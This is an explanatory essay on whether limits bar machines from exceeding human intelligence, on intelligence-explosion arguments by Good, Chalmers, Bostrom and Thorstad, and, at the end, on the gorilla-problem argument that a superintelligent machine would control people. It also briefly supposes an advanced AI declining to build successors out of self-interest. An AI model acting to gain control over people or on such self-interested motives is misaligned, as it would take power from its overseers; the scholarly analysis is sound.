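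The limit applies to people too, unless they can do something that no program can. People also seem not to have reached it yet. In 2024, an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians finished working out which Turing machines with two symbols and five internal states eventually stop, about sixty years after Tibor Radó posed the problem. Logicians have described a machine with 745 states whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle, if those axioms are consistent. The axioms may also fail to settle the behaviour of much smaller machines, but nobody has shown that they fail for one with six states.

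A related difficulty affects proofs by induction, which show that a statement holds for the first number and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Often the proof works only if one first thinks of a stronger statement, and no general method can calculate in advance how complicated that statement has to be. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) concludes that automated provers appear no better off than human mathematicians in this respect. It adds that provers could not yet find the right statement by insight, as people do, rather than by brute search. The manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 suggest that machines have improved at this, but no improvement can produce a method that always works.

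### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, in a paper from 1959, and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that machines have a limit of this kind and people don't. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take any set of axioms and rules that a program could apply and that covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when the rules can't prove it. If the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, they can't prove G, so G is true. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

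1. Suppose that some program can prove exactly what a human mathematician can.
2. If the program is consistent, it can't prove its own G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that the program can't, which contradicts the first step.

The standard reply is that the third step fails. The mathematician can conclude from Gödel's theorem only that G is true if the program is consistent, and the program can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the program is consistent. But the program matches all her mathematical reasoning, so she would have to know that her reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians can't be sure of that. Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms for arithmetic that seemed right to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out that they led to a contradiction.

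The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses this objection and several others. One uses the philosopher C. H. Whiteley's sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. That doesn't make everyone else more intelligent than Lucas. Likewise, a machine's failure to prove its own Gödel sentence doesn't make it less intelligent than us.

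Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, machines could still exceed people. Penrose thinks the brain uses physical processes that no program can imitate, but engineers might then build a machine that uses them too. A program could also be unable to prove one peculiar truth about itself and still prove far more theorems than any person. The AI proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute Lucas, whose argument requires only one unprovable truth for each machine.

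### Problems that grow too fast

Other problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through ten towns has 181,440 routes to compare. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16 routes, and with 60 there are roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods avoid comparing every route, but in the worst cases the time they take still grows exponentially with the number of towns.

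The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Many people have looked for such methods without success, so most experts believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

Greater speed helps little when the number of steps a problem takes grows exponentially with its size. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a person taking one step a second could solve it up to size 24 in a year. In the same time, a computer taking 10^18 steps a second could reach size 84, and one a million times faster could reach only 104.

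People are subject to this limit too. According to *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, cognitive scientists generally assume that people have only the abilities that a mind with limited resources can exercise in a realistic time. For example, someone planning a trip round twenty towns settles for a good route instead of finding the best one.

A machine can also settle for a good answer, and it can often do better, because the worst cases may be rare in practice. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter. The time required for perfect chess play grows exponentially with the size of the board, but programs beat every person at ordinary chess without having to play perfectly.

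### Why no learner is best at everything

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning methods perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely (Wolpert 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). The theorems are often quoted, less carefully, as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table compares two rules. One always predicts T, and the other predicts T on the first day and after that predicts whatever happened the day before.

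| History | Mistakes if one always predicts T | Mistakes if one follows the day before |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Both rules make 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. So does each of the 128 possible rules, including one that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far. But the tie depends on giving every history the same weight. Suppose the first day is as likely to be good as bad, and each later day has a 90 per cent chance of being like the one before. The rule that follows the day before then makes 0.7 mistakes on average, while always predicting T makes 1.5.

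If every history has the same weight, then after two bad days NNT and NNN are equally likely, so the two bad days are no evidence about the third day. The same is true after a thousand bad days. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore agree with critics who say that a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, it isn't surprising that all learners do equally well.

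Our world is very different from a typical possible world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive* (2023) gives a formula which implies that fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be compressed by 20 bits or more. But ordinary English text can usually be compressed to a fraction of its length because it is full of patterns. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a learner can succeed in general if it prefers simple theories and its environment has some structure, even if it doesn't know in advance what that structure is.

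Wolpert denies that the theorems are an argument for a uniform distribution. He uses it to show that anyone who prefers one method to another is assuming something about the world. Scientists, for example, test theories on data that the theories weren't built to fit, and keep the ones that do best. Averaged over all possible problems, someone who kept the theories that did worst would do equally well. That would be a foolish way to work, but Wolpert says nobody has precisely stated the assumption that makes it foolish. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs to justify the uniform distribution and hasn't. They accept the weaker result that every learner relying on data alone fails in some situation where another would succeed.

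Neither version sets a limit near the human level. If the theorems ruled out a machine more intelligent than a person, they would also rule out a person more intelligent than a fly, since a fly's guesses are as good as a person's over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems cover only methods with fixed rules, which may leave out everyday human reasoning. But to exempt people on these grounds, a critic would have to show that no set of rules could describe human thought, which Lucas failed to do.

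### Energy and distance

Physics sets a minimum price for some steps in a computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information gives off at least this much heat:

energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per erasure. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could power nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

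On a rough estimate, the brain sends at most about 10^15 signals a second across the junctions between its neurons. If all its energy went on those signals, each would use 2 × 10^−14 joules, almost seven million times the minimum needed to erase one bit. The comparison is loose, because one signal may be equivalent to many erasures. The minimum also applies only to erasing information, and a computer that could run every step backwards would in principle avoid it. Still, human thought seems to be very far from this limit. Nobody knows how much intelligence a given number of erasures would produce, so the gap doesn't show that there could be minds seven million times as intelligent as ours.

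Other physical limits are even more remote. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, though only at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees.

The speed of light is a more practical constraint, because it limits how large a mind can be before communication between its parts becomes too slow. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the width of the earth, while the fastest nerve fibres could carry a signal across a brain in little more than one millisecond. Each part of a planet-sized computer could do an enormous amount of work, but signals between distant parts would take longer than they do in a brain. This delay is hardly a problem for a machine the size of a building.

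### Forecasting a chaotic system

A system is chaotic if small differences in how it starts grow quickly into large ones. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, that we can measure today's temperature to within 1/32 of a degree, and that the forecast is useless once its error reaches four degrees. The forecast then lasts for:

2 × log₂ (4 ÷ 1/32) = 2 × 7 = 14 days

If we measure a thousand times more precisely, the error has to double about ten more times before it reaches four degrees, because 2^10 is 1,024. This adds only about 20 days to the forecast. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40 days. To forecast a whole year ahead, we would need measurements nearly 10^53 times more precise, which no thermometer could provide.

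Some systems may be impossible to predict beyond a fixed time, however precisely we measure them. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that the weather might be one of them, because errors in small patterns, such as gusts, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. If removing the errors from the largest patterns added eight days to a forecast, removing them from patterns half that size added four more, and so on, the total would be 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which never exceeds 16 days, however small the patterns we measure.

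These limits apply to every forecaster, but people haven't necessarily reached them. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a program that learned from decades of weather records. It beat the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of the measures in its tests, which covered forecasts up to ten days ahead. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the same measurements, but even a superintelligent machine couldn't tell us whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

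### Experiments that take time

Much of what we know came from experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment run faster. If doctors want to know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years, they have to wait five years. Suppose a ten-year research project takes four years of thinking and six years of waiting for results. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, so it would finish only 1.67 times as fast.

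It could save more time by choosing better experiments, but that has a limit too. An experiment with two possible outcomes can at best halve the number of remaining explanations. If a million explanations are equally likely at the start, even a perfect scientist usually needs about 20 such experiments to find the right explanation, while a poor scientist might need hundreds.

How close people are to this limit probably varies by subject. In particle physics, where a new accelerator can take decades to build, a cleverer planner might gain little. In medicine, experiments can often run side by side, and a machine that could predict which drugs will fail would avoid many useless trials. Pure mathematics hardly needs experiments, so this limit is no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level there. Discoveries may also get harder as a subject matures, but that is a separate limit.

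### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

None of these limits clearly falls at the human level. Two recent arguments are meant to show that some limit does, at least for machines. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give the more mathematical one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that building a machine with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the time or data needed becomes astronomical as situations get more complex.

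In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia works in ideal conditions. She can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited size that chooses human behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show five of them in some situation, a random guess is right 5 per cent of the time, and her program has to do a little better. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

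The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and is promised that either a small, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. An earlier result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that finding out which is true is intractable. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, we could give it these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the labels would have to be predictable. Her method would solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have such a method.

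Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, while Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is one highly structured pattern. Her method might learn how people behave and still fail on the strange examples in the proof. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a set of towns is very hard in general but easy if all the towns lie along one straight road.

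Guerzhoy also points out that the proof could use the labels of photographs in the ImageNet collection instead of human behaviour. The same reasoning would show that no machine could learn to label the photographs, though machines have been doing so since 2012. It would even show that a machine couldn't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including ones that produce patterns nobody can learn. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include the written working, learning may become much easier. If they don't, the task may be hopeless for an uninteresting reason, like decoding a message without the key. He adds that any repair must define "human-like" precisely, and he doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour. But his objection defeats the proof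 as it stands, because the proof, like careless uses of the no-free-lunch theorems, applies a result about all possible problems to the ones we actually face.

Even a sound version of the proof would show only how the resources needed grow with the complexity of a situation, not at what point they become too great. The proof also concerns behaving like a person, which a machine doesn't have to do to outperform one. AlphaZero, for example, became better than humans at chess without learning from any human games.

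In June 2026, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quoted van Rooij as saying that, even with astronomical resources, AI companies "won’t even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. She called their systems decoys that look impressive but can't replace the real thing. Recent results partly support her, since a model that gets full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new memories isn't much like a person. But they count heavily against the stronger claim that machines can't match what people do. Models now predict how human texts continue far better than chance and solve many problems at or above the level of experts.

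### Whether minds are too complex to model

The other argument comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book from 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses it into roughly these steps:

1. To build artificial general intelligence, engineers have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex, dynamic system.
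3. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
4. So artificial general intelligence is impossible, at least on computers.

According to a review by Simon (2023), they have in mind a demanding kind of complexity with seven features, including chaos, a supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, and a constantly changing boundary with the environment. Simon adds that the argument applies to complex systems in a machine's surroundings as well as to the brain.

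The third step is plausible if it means that nobody could predict exactly what a particular brain will do next week, since tiny errors in the model might grow until the forecast was useless, as with the weather. But intelligence doesn't require an exact copy of any particular brain. Two copies of a weather model that start slightly differently will predict different storms for next month, yet both will produce realistic weather. A copy of a brain could likewise behave differently from the original and still think well. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that perfect emulation is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and don't rule out other kinds of theory.

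The first step is weaker still. Natural selection produced brains without any model of them, and engineers built aircraft without emulating birds. Developers of language models wrote programs that adjust themselves to examples, without starting from a mathematical theory of conversation, and nobody fully understands what the programs learned. If the argument is instead that a machine needs a complete model of its surroundings to act well, then people couldn't act well either. A driver in a busy city has no complete model of the traffic, the weather and everyone's intentions, and copes by watching and reacting.

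The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the* (2022) quoted Smith as saying that machine learning can outperform people in "completely rule-determined confined settings". He contrasted these with open environments, where the human brain discovers the rules every day. The philosopher Ernie Lepore, who recommended the book, wrote that every dialogue is different, so the patterns a machine has learned from old ones never work on new ones. Language models have since held sensible conversations with hundreds of millions of people on subjects those people chose, which is hard to reconcile with Lepore's conclusion.

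Smith's contrast has held up a little better. Mathematics and programming have clear rules, and the complex medical cases that Microsoft's system diagnosed came in writing, with much of the confusion of a real clinic removed. But driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in Phoenix since 2020, among pedestrians and other drivers who don't always follow the rules. The taxis run only in areas the company has mapped, and people are on call to help. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the core argument is the same in the book's second edition. That argument may still be right about one way to build a machine, copying a living brain so exactly that the copy does whatever the original would have done.

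## Inferring a rise from slightly above human to far above

Good argued that if engineers built a machine slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person, far more intelligent machines would soon follow. His reason was that such a machine could design a better one than people can, and that one could design a better one still.

Chalmers developed this idea into a three-step argument. The first step goes from people to human-level AI, and rests partly on the argument from evolution. The second goes from human-level AI to AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and the third goes from AI+ to AI++, or superintelligence. He allows decades for each of the last two steps. He thinks motives are the most likely obstacle, since an AI+ system might decide that building a successor was not in its interests.

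### From one generation to the next

The second step relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is an example. Copying a human brain in a computer probably isn't an extendible method, but he thinks copied brains would still help, because researchers could run them on faster computers or in large groups and have them look for one that is.

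The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers answered that a method only has to extend far enough to get past the human level, and that he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods.

The third step works like a row of dominoes. Call the first machine that exceeds every person AI₁, and call whoever designed it AI₀. The amount by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ is δ, the Greek letter delta. The argument then goes:

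1. AI₁ exists.
2. Whenever one generation exists, it will create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless something stops it.
3. Enough increases of δ add up to AI++.
4. So there will be AI++, unless something stops it.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, the best machine it can design is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the best machine they could design.

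Suppose that every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, and that a hundred times human intelligence counts as superintelligence. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. This is about 97 for n = 48 and about 107 for n = 49, so the 49th generation is the first superintelligent one. The proportionality thesis therefore only has to hold for about fifty generations of one kind of machine.

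### Gains that shrink

Each generation of machines could be better at design than the last without any of them rising far above human level. Chalmers considers a case where the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations there are. This limit depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. In the table below, the first gain is always 10 per cent.

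| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Highest level ever reached, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| The same | No limit |
| 99 per cent | About 17,000 |
| 98 per cent | About 130 |
| 97 per cent | About 26 |
| 90 per cent | About 2.7 |
| 50 per cent | About 1.21 |

Even if intelligence can increase without limit, it may do so very slowly. Suppose the first generation gains 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, the third 3.3 per cent, and so on, with each gain equal to 10 per cent divided by the generation's number. Intelligence eventually passes every level, but it takes about 6 × 10^19 generations to become a hundred times greater. At one generation a second, that would take almost two trillion years.

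McDermott also raised this problem, pointing out that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his premise rules out such a series because it requires every increase to be at least δ. That is correct, but the dispute is then over whether the premise is true.

Chalmers believes this because small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what gets designed. His example is Turing, who helped create the computer, while an average person would have created "nothing of importance". If anything, he expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to produce a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

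In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is far too little evidence, because Chalmers generalises from a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability, since many people alive at the time may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's design ability was only slightly above average, or whether his machines could design anything at all.

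These objections are strong, because a supporter of the proportionality thesis needs a series of designers, each designed by the one before, and the history of computing before the 2020s contains no such series. But the objections don't show that the thesis is false, and Thorstad accepts that it may have held at some points in the history of AI.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody that tests the argument well. If we trained a superteacher who was better than every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers, the superteacher could train an even better teacher, and there would be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects this. As Chalmers says, a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limited capacity of the human brain would probably shrink the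 gains.

Anyone who accepts Good's argument but not the parody has to explain how designing machines differs from teaching. One plausible difference is that a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have, while a designer can change any part of a machine. This removes one cause of shrinking gains, but there may be others.

### Replacing intelligence with other abilities

Some people reject the argument because they don't believe that intelligence is a single measurable property. Chalmers offers them a version that replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. We must be able to create a system with more G than we have, and any increase in a system's G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the G it can give its successors. H is an ability we care about, and a system with enough G must be able to reach any level of it. If these conditions hold and nothing interferes,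 G will grow very large and H will grow with it.

For example, G might be programming ability and H the ability to solve some type of reasoning problem. H doesn't need to rise as fast as G. If G must rise a thousandfold for H to rise a hundredfold, and G rises by 10 per cent a generation, the process takes 73 generations instead of 49.

The system with the most G doesn't need to have much H, either. A violin maker can make an excellent violin without playing well. In Chalmers's example, better designers probably won't be happier, but they might become better at creating happy systems, so happiness could increase in the systems they build.

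This version avoids the dispute about whether intelligence exists, but it still has to assume proportionality. A programmer who is 10 per cent better than another won't necessarily write a program that is 10 per cent better at programming. This version also adds an assumption about how G and H are connected, which Chalmers calls a substantive open question. If AI models have many separate abilities that companies pay to improve one by one, as Epoch AI suspects, a large rise in programming ability might improve scientific judgement only a little.

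Chalmers also admits that his argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If it works on one measure, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose people score 100 and each generation of machines scores 10 per cent more than the last. If we replace each score with its logarithm to base 10, the machines are the same, but people now score 2, AI₁ scores 2.041 and AI₂ scores 2.083. Each generation adds the same 0.041, so the percentage gains start at about 2 per cent and keep shrinking. The 49th generation has just over twice the human score, and a hundredfold increase takes 4,784 generations.

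He responds by allowing only measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough for "a hundred times human" to describe something far beyond us. This is reasonable, but intelligence has no agreed ratio scale, and intuitions about minds nobody has met are a poor basis for choosing one. A claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down may therefore be true on one sensible measure and false on another.

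### Bostrom's eighteen months

Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the speed of the rise as a ratio:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means the amount of design work, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Yudkowsky uses the term differently, for a measure of how well a system steers events. Recalcitrance is the amount of design work needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a team doubles its effort while the problem becomes twice as hard, progress continues at the same speed.

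Once the system does most of the design work itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Exponential growth can still be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

Bostrom's most striking example assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is also twice as easy to improve. Intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if outside engineers and the system each do half the design work at the start, and if the engineers alone would have doubled the system's intelligence in 18 months. Starting from 1, intelligence after t months is then:

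I = 2^(t/18) ÷ (2 − 2^(t/18))

It reaches about 3.8 after a year and 25 after 17 months. Most of the growth comes in the last few days before 18 months, when 2^(t/18) equals 2 and the formula divides by zero.

Bostrom justifies the falling recalcitrance by appealing to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. He infers that this, together with better software, doubled the capacity of AI systems roughly every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance fell. Thorstad objects that more transistors don't bring a proportionate increase in intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant, since by 2014 it took eighteen times as much research as in 1971 to double the capacity of chips. On Bostrom's own formula, such a rise in recalcitrance would produce growth slower than exponential.

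Bostrom also gives reasons that don't depend on Moore's law. Engineers might simplify a copied brain so that it ran faster, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or buy it more hardware. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but much too modest to produce an intelligence explosion. A single clever idea in software might produce one, but he points out that nobody has given evidence that such an idea exists.

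### Why growth might not last

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts only that very fast growth would continue long enough to take them far beyond it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model of the world's population that fitted the past well but included nothing that could slow growth, and its curve reached infinity in 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the projections Thorstad cites show it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

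AI research could slow because good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch are soon gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Artificial researchers might cope better with the huge amount that a scientist now has to learn, but they would still have only the harder ideas left to find.

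This effect doesn't rule out an explosion, because the number of researchers could rise too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a model that economists developed and others have since applied to AI. In this model A is how efficiently AI programs use computing power. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, and:

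speed of progress is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ is how much extra researchers help, which is at most 1 because they get in one another's way, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, doubling A makes progress about 2.5 times as fast, so the percentage growth rate also increases. If β is 1.2, doubling A makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and growth is slower than exponential. The question is therefore whether extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and Thorstad's examples don't answer it. Even if they do, that would show only that the amount of artificial labour could explode, because the researchers in this model increase in number, not in intelligence.

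His objection about bottlenecks is harder to avoid. If nine-tenths of a process runs s times as fast and the rest can't go any faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s)

The overall speedup is about 5.3 when s = 10 and 9.9 when s = 1,000, and it never exceeds 10. In AI research the slow tenth might be building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish. A more intelligent designer may find a way to do without the slow part, just as a company that can't get better chips may still write better software. But a supporter of an intelligence explosion needs a way around every major bottleneck, since a single remaining one is enough for Thorstad's argument.

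Resources could also run out. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply to one way of making computers, not to intelligence itself, but even a temporary obstacle could interrupt an intelligence explosion for years.

Thorstad's last objection is that performance rises slowly with computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved by roughly equal steps. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

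Part of this objection depends on the choice of scale. Researchers measure chess skill by Elo rating, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating them, and an 800-point lead raises the odds to about a hundred to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure on which performance has grown exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess are one. But they still have to show that this measure is relevant to a machine's ability to design its successor.

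### Less extreme versions

Thorstad softened his criticism slightly before publication. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, his working paper (Thorstad 2022), called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" is fairer, since most of his objections show that nobody has given good reasons to expect sustained explosive growth, not that it couldn't happen.

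Some of Thorstad's opponents have moved closer to his position. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which answers recent philosophical critics, defends the hypothesis that technology will progress rapidly once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This hypothesis is much weaker than the one Thorstad set out to refute, because rapid progress needn't make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improving AI systems could quickly change in ways that matter for safety.

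In 2012 Chalmers had already described what might happen if machines could never be much more intelligent than people. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a being might have no thoughts that those scientists couldn't have had, but he places it at least as far above us as we are above a dog. This reply relies only on speed and numbers, so it doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis. But it does little to answer the objection about bottlenecks, since faster thinking would not have produced the uranium in a second.

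### The length of a generation

Chalmers's 49 generations would take 24 and a half years at six months each, about four years at a month each, and seven weeks at a day each. He expects the later generations to come quickly because AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. But a generation includes everything needed to produce the next machine, such as training and testing, and faster thinking shortens only part of that.

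*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the length of a generation determines whether intelligence could become infinite by some date, as in Bostrom's example. For this to happen, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any fixed amount.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years. But the total stays finite only if the times shrink quickly enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a hundred generations take about 5.2 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total grows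 without limit as more are added.

If every generation takes at least a week, intelligence can't become infinite by any date, even if each machine is a billion times as intelligent as its designer. Bostrom's formula gives a different answer because it treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next.

The paper argues that generations are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training run of a language model takes months. An AI system can rewrite its harness (the software around the model) in seconds, but the gains from doing so will probably run out soon if the model itself never changes.

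According to the paper, any explosion should therefore go through several phases. At first, progress is exponential, and people set its speed. As AI takes over more of the research, generations get shorter and the rate of growth rises. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it levels off as the machines approach some limit, which could lie well below the greatest possible intelligence.

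Showing that intelligence cannot become infinite leaves nearly every other outcome possible. If intelligence doubled every month, it would grow more than a thousandfold in ten months. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Measuring AI's share of AI research

AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Programs have found faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks use, and have written code for new systems and run experiments on them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The company also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

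These two findings are consistent. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The calculation is rough, because a quarter of the work may not take a quarter of the time, and a company can use the hours it saves to start more projects.

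For the same reason, the absence of a doubling is only weak evidence against a later explosion. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and if it did 99 per cent, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest to automate. If the rise from 1 to 26 per cent continued in a straight line, it would reach 100 per cent in about a year and a half, but two data points don't show how hard the remaining tasks are.

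A rising growth rate wouldn't settle the matter either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows what kind of curve the growth follows. It warns in particular against relying on METR's time horizons. A model that never failed at the kinds of tasks in the test could have an infinite horizon and still be unable to learn from experience as a person does.

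The paper suggests requiring AI companies to report how long each generation takes, which outsiders could check more easily than a rating of who led the research. The gain from each generation will be harder to measure. If the first gain is 10 per cent, the final level is five times as high when each later gain is 98 per cent of the one before as when it is 97 per cent, and no existing test of intelligence is precise enough to distinguish them.

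## Inferring power from intelligence

Even if machines become far more intelligent than people, it takes a further argument to show that they would have power over us. The usual argument compares us with gorillas. In his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves, and that our fate would likewise depend on what a superintelligent machine did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes his remark that, about ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the line that led to us.

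### The steps of the analogy

Written out, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People control what happens to gorillas.
2. They can do so because they are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. Greater intelligence would give a machine the same kind of control over people.
4. So a machine that is sufficiently more intelligent than people will control what happens to them.

Nobody seriously disputes the first step. A government can protect a forest where gorillas live or let a company cut it down, and the gorillas can't influence the choice. The second step is a claim about causes, and intelligence isn't the only difference between people and gorillas. People also have language and more skilful hands, and they outnumber gorillas by more than ten thousand to one.

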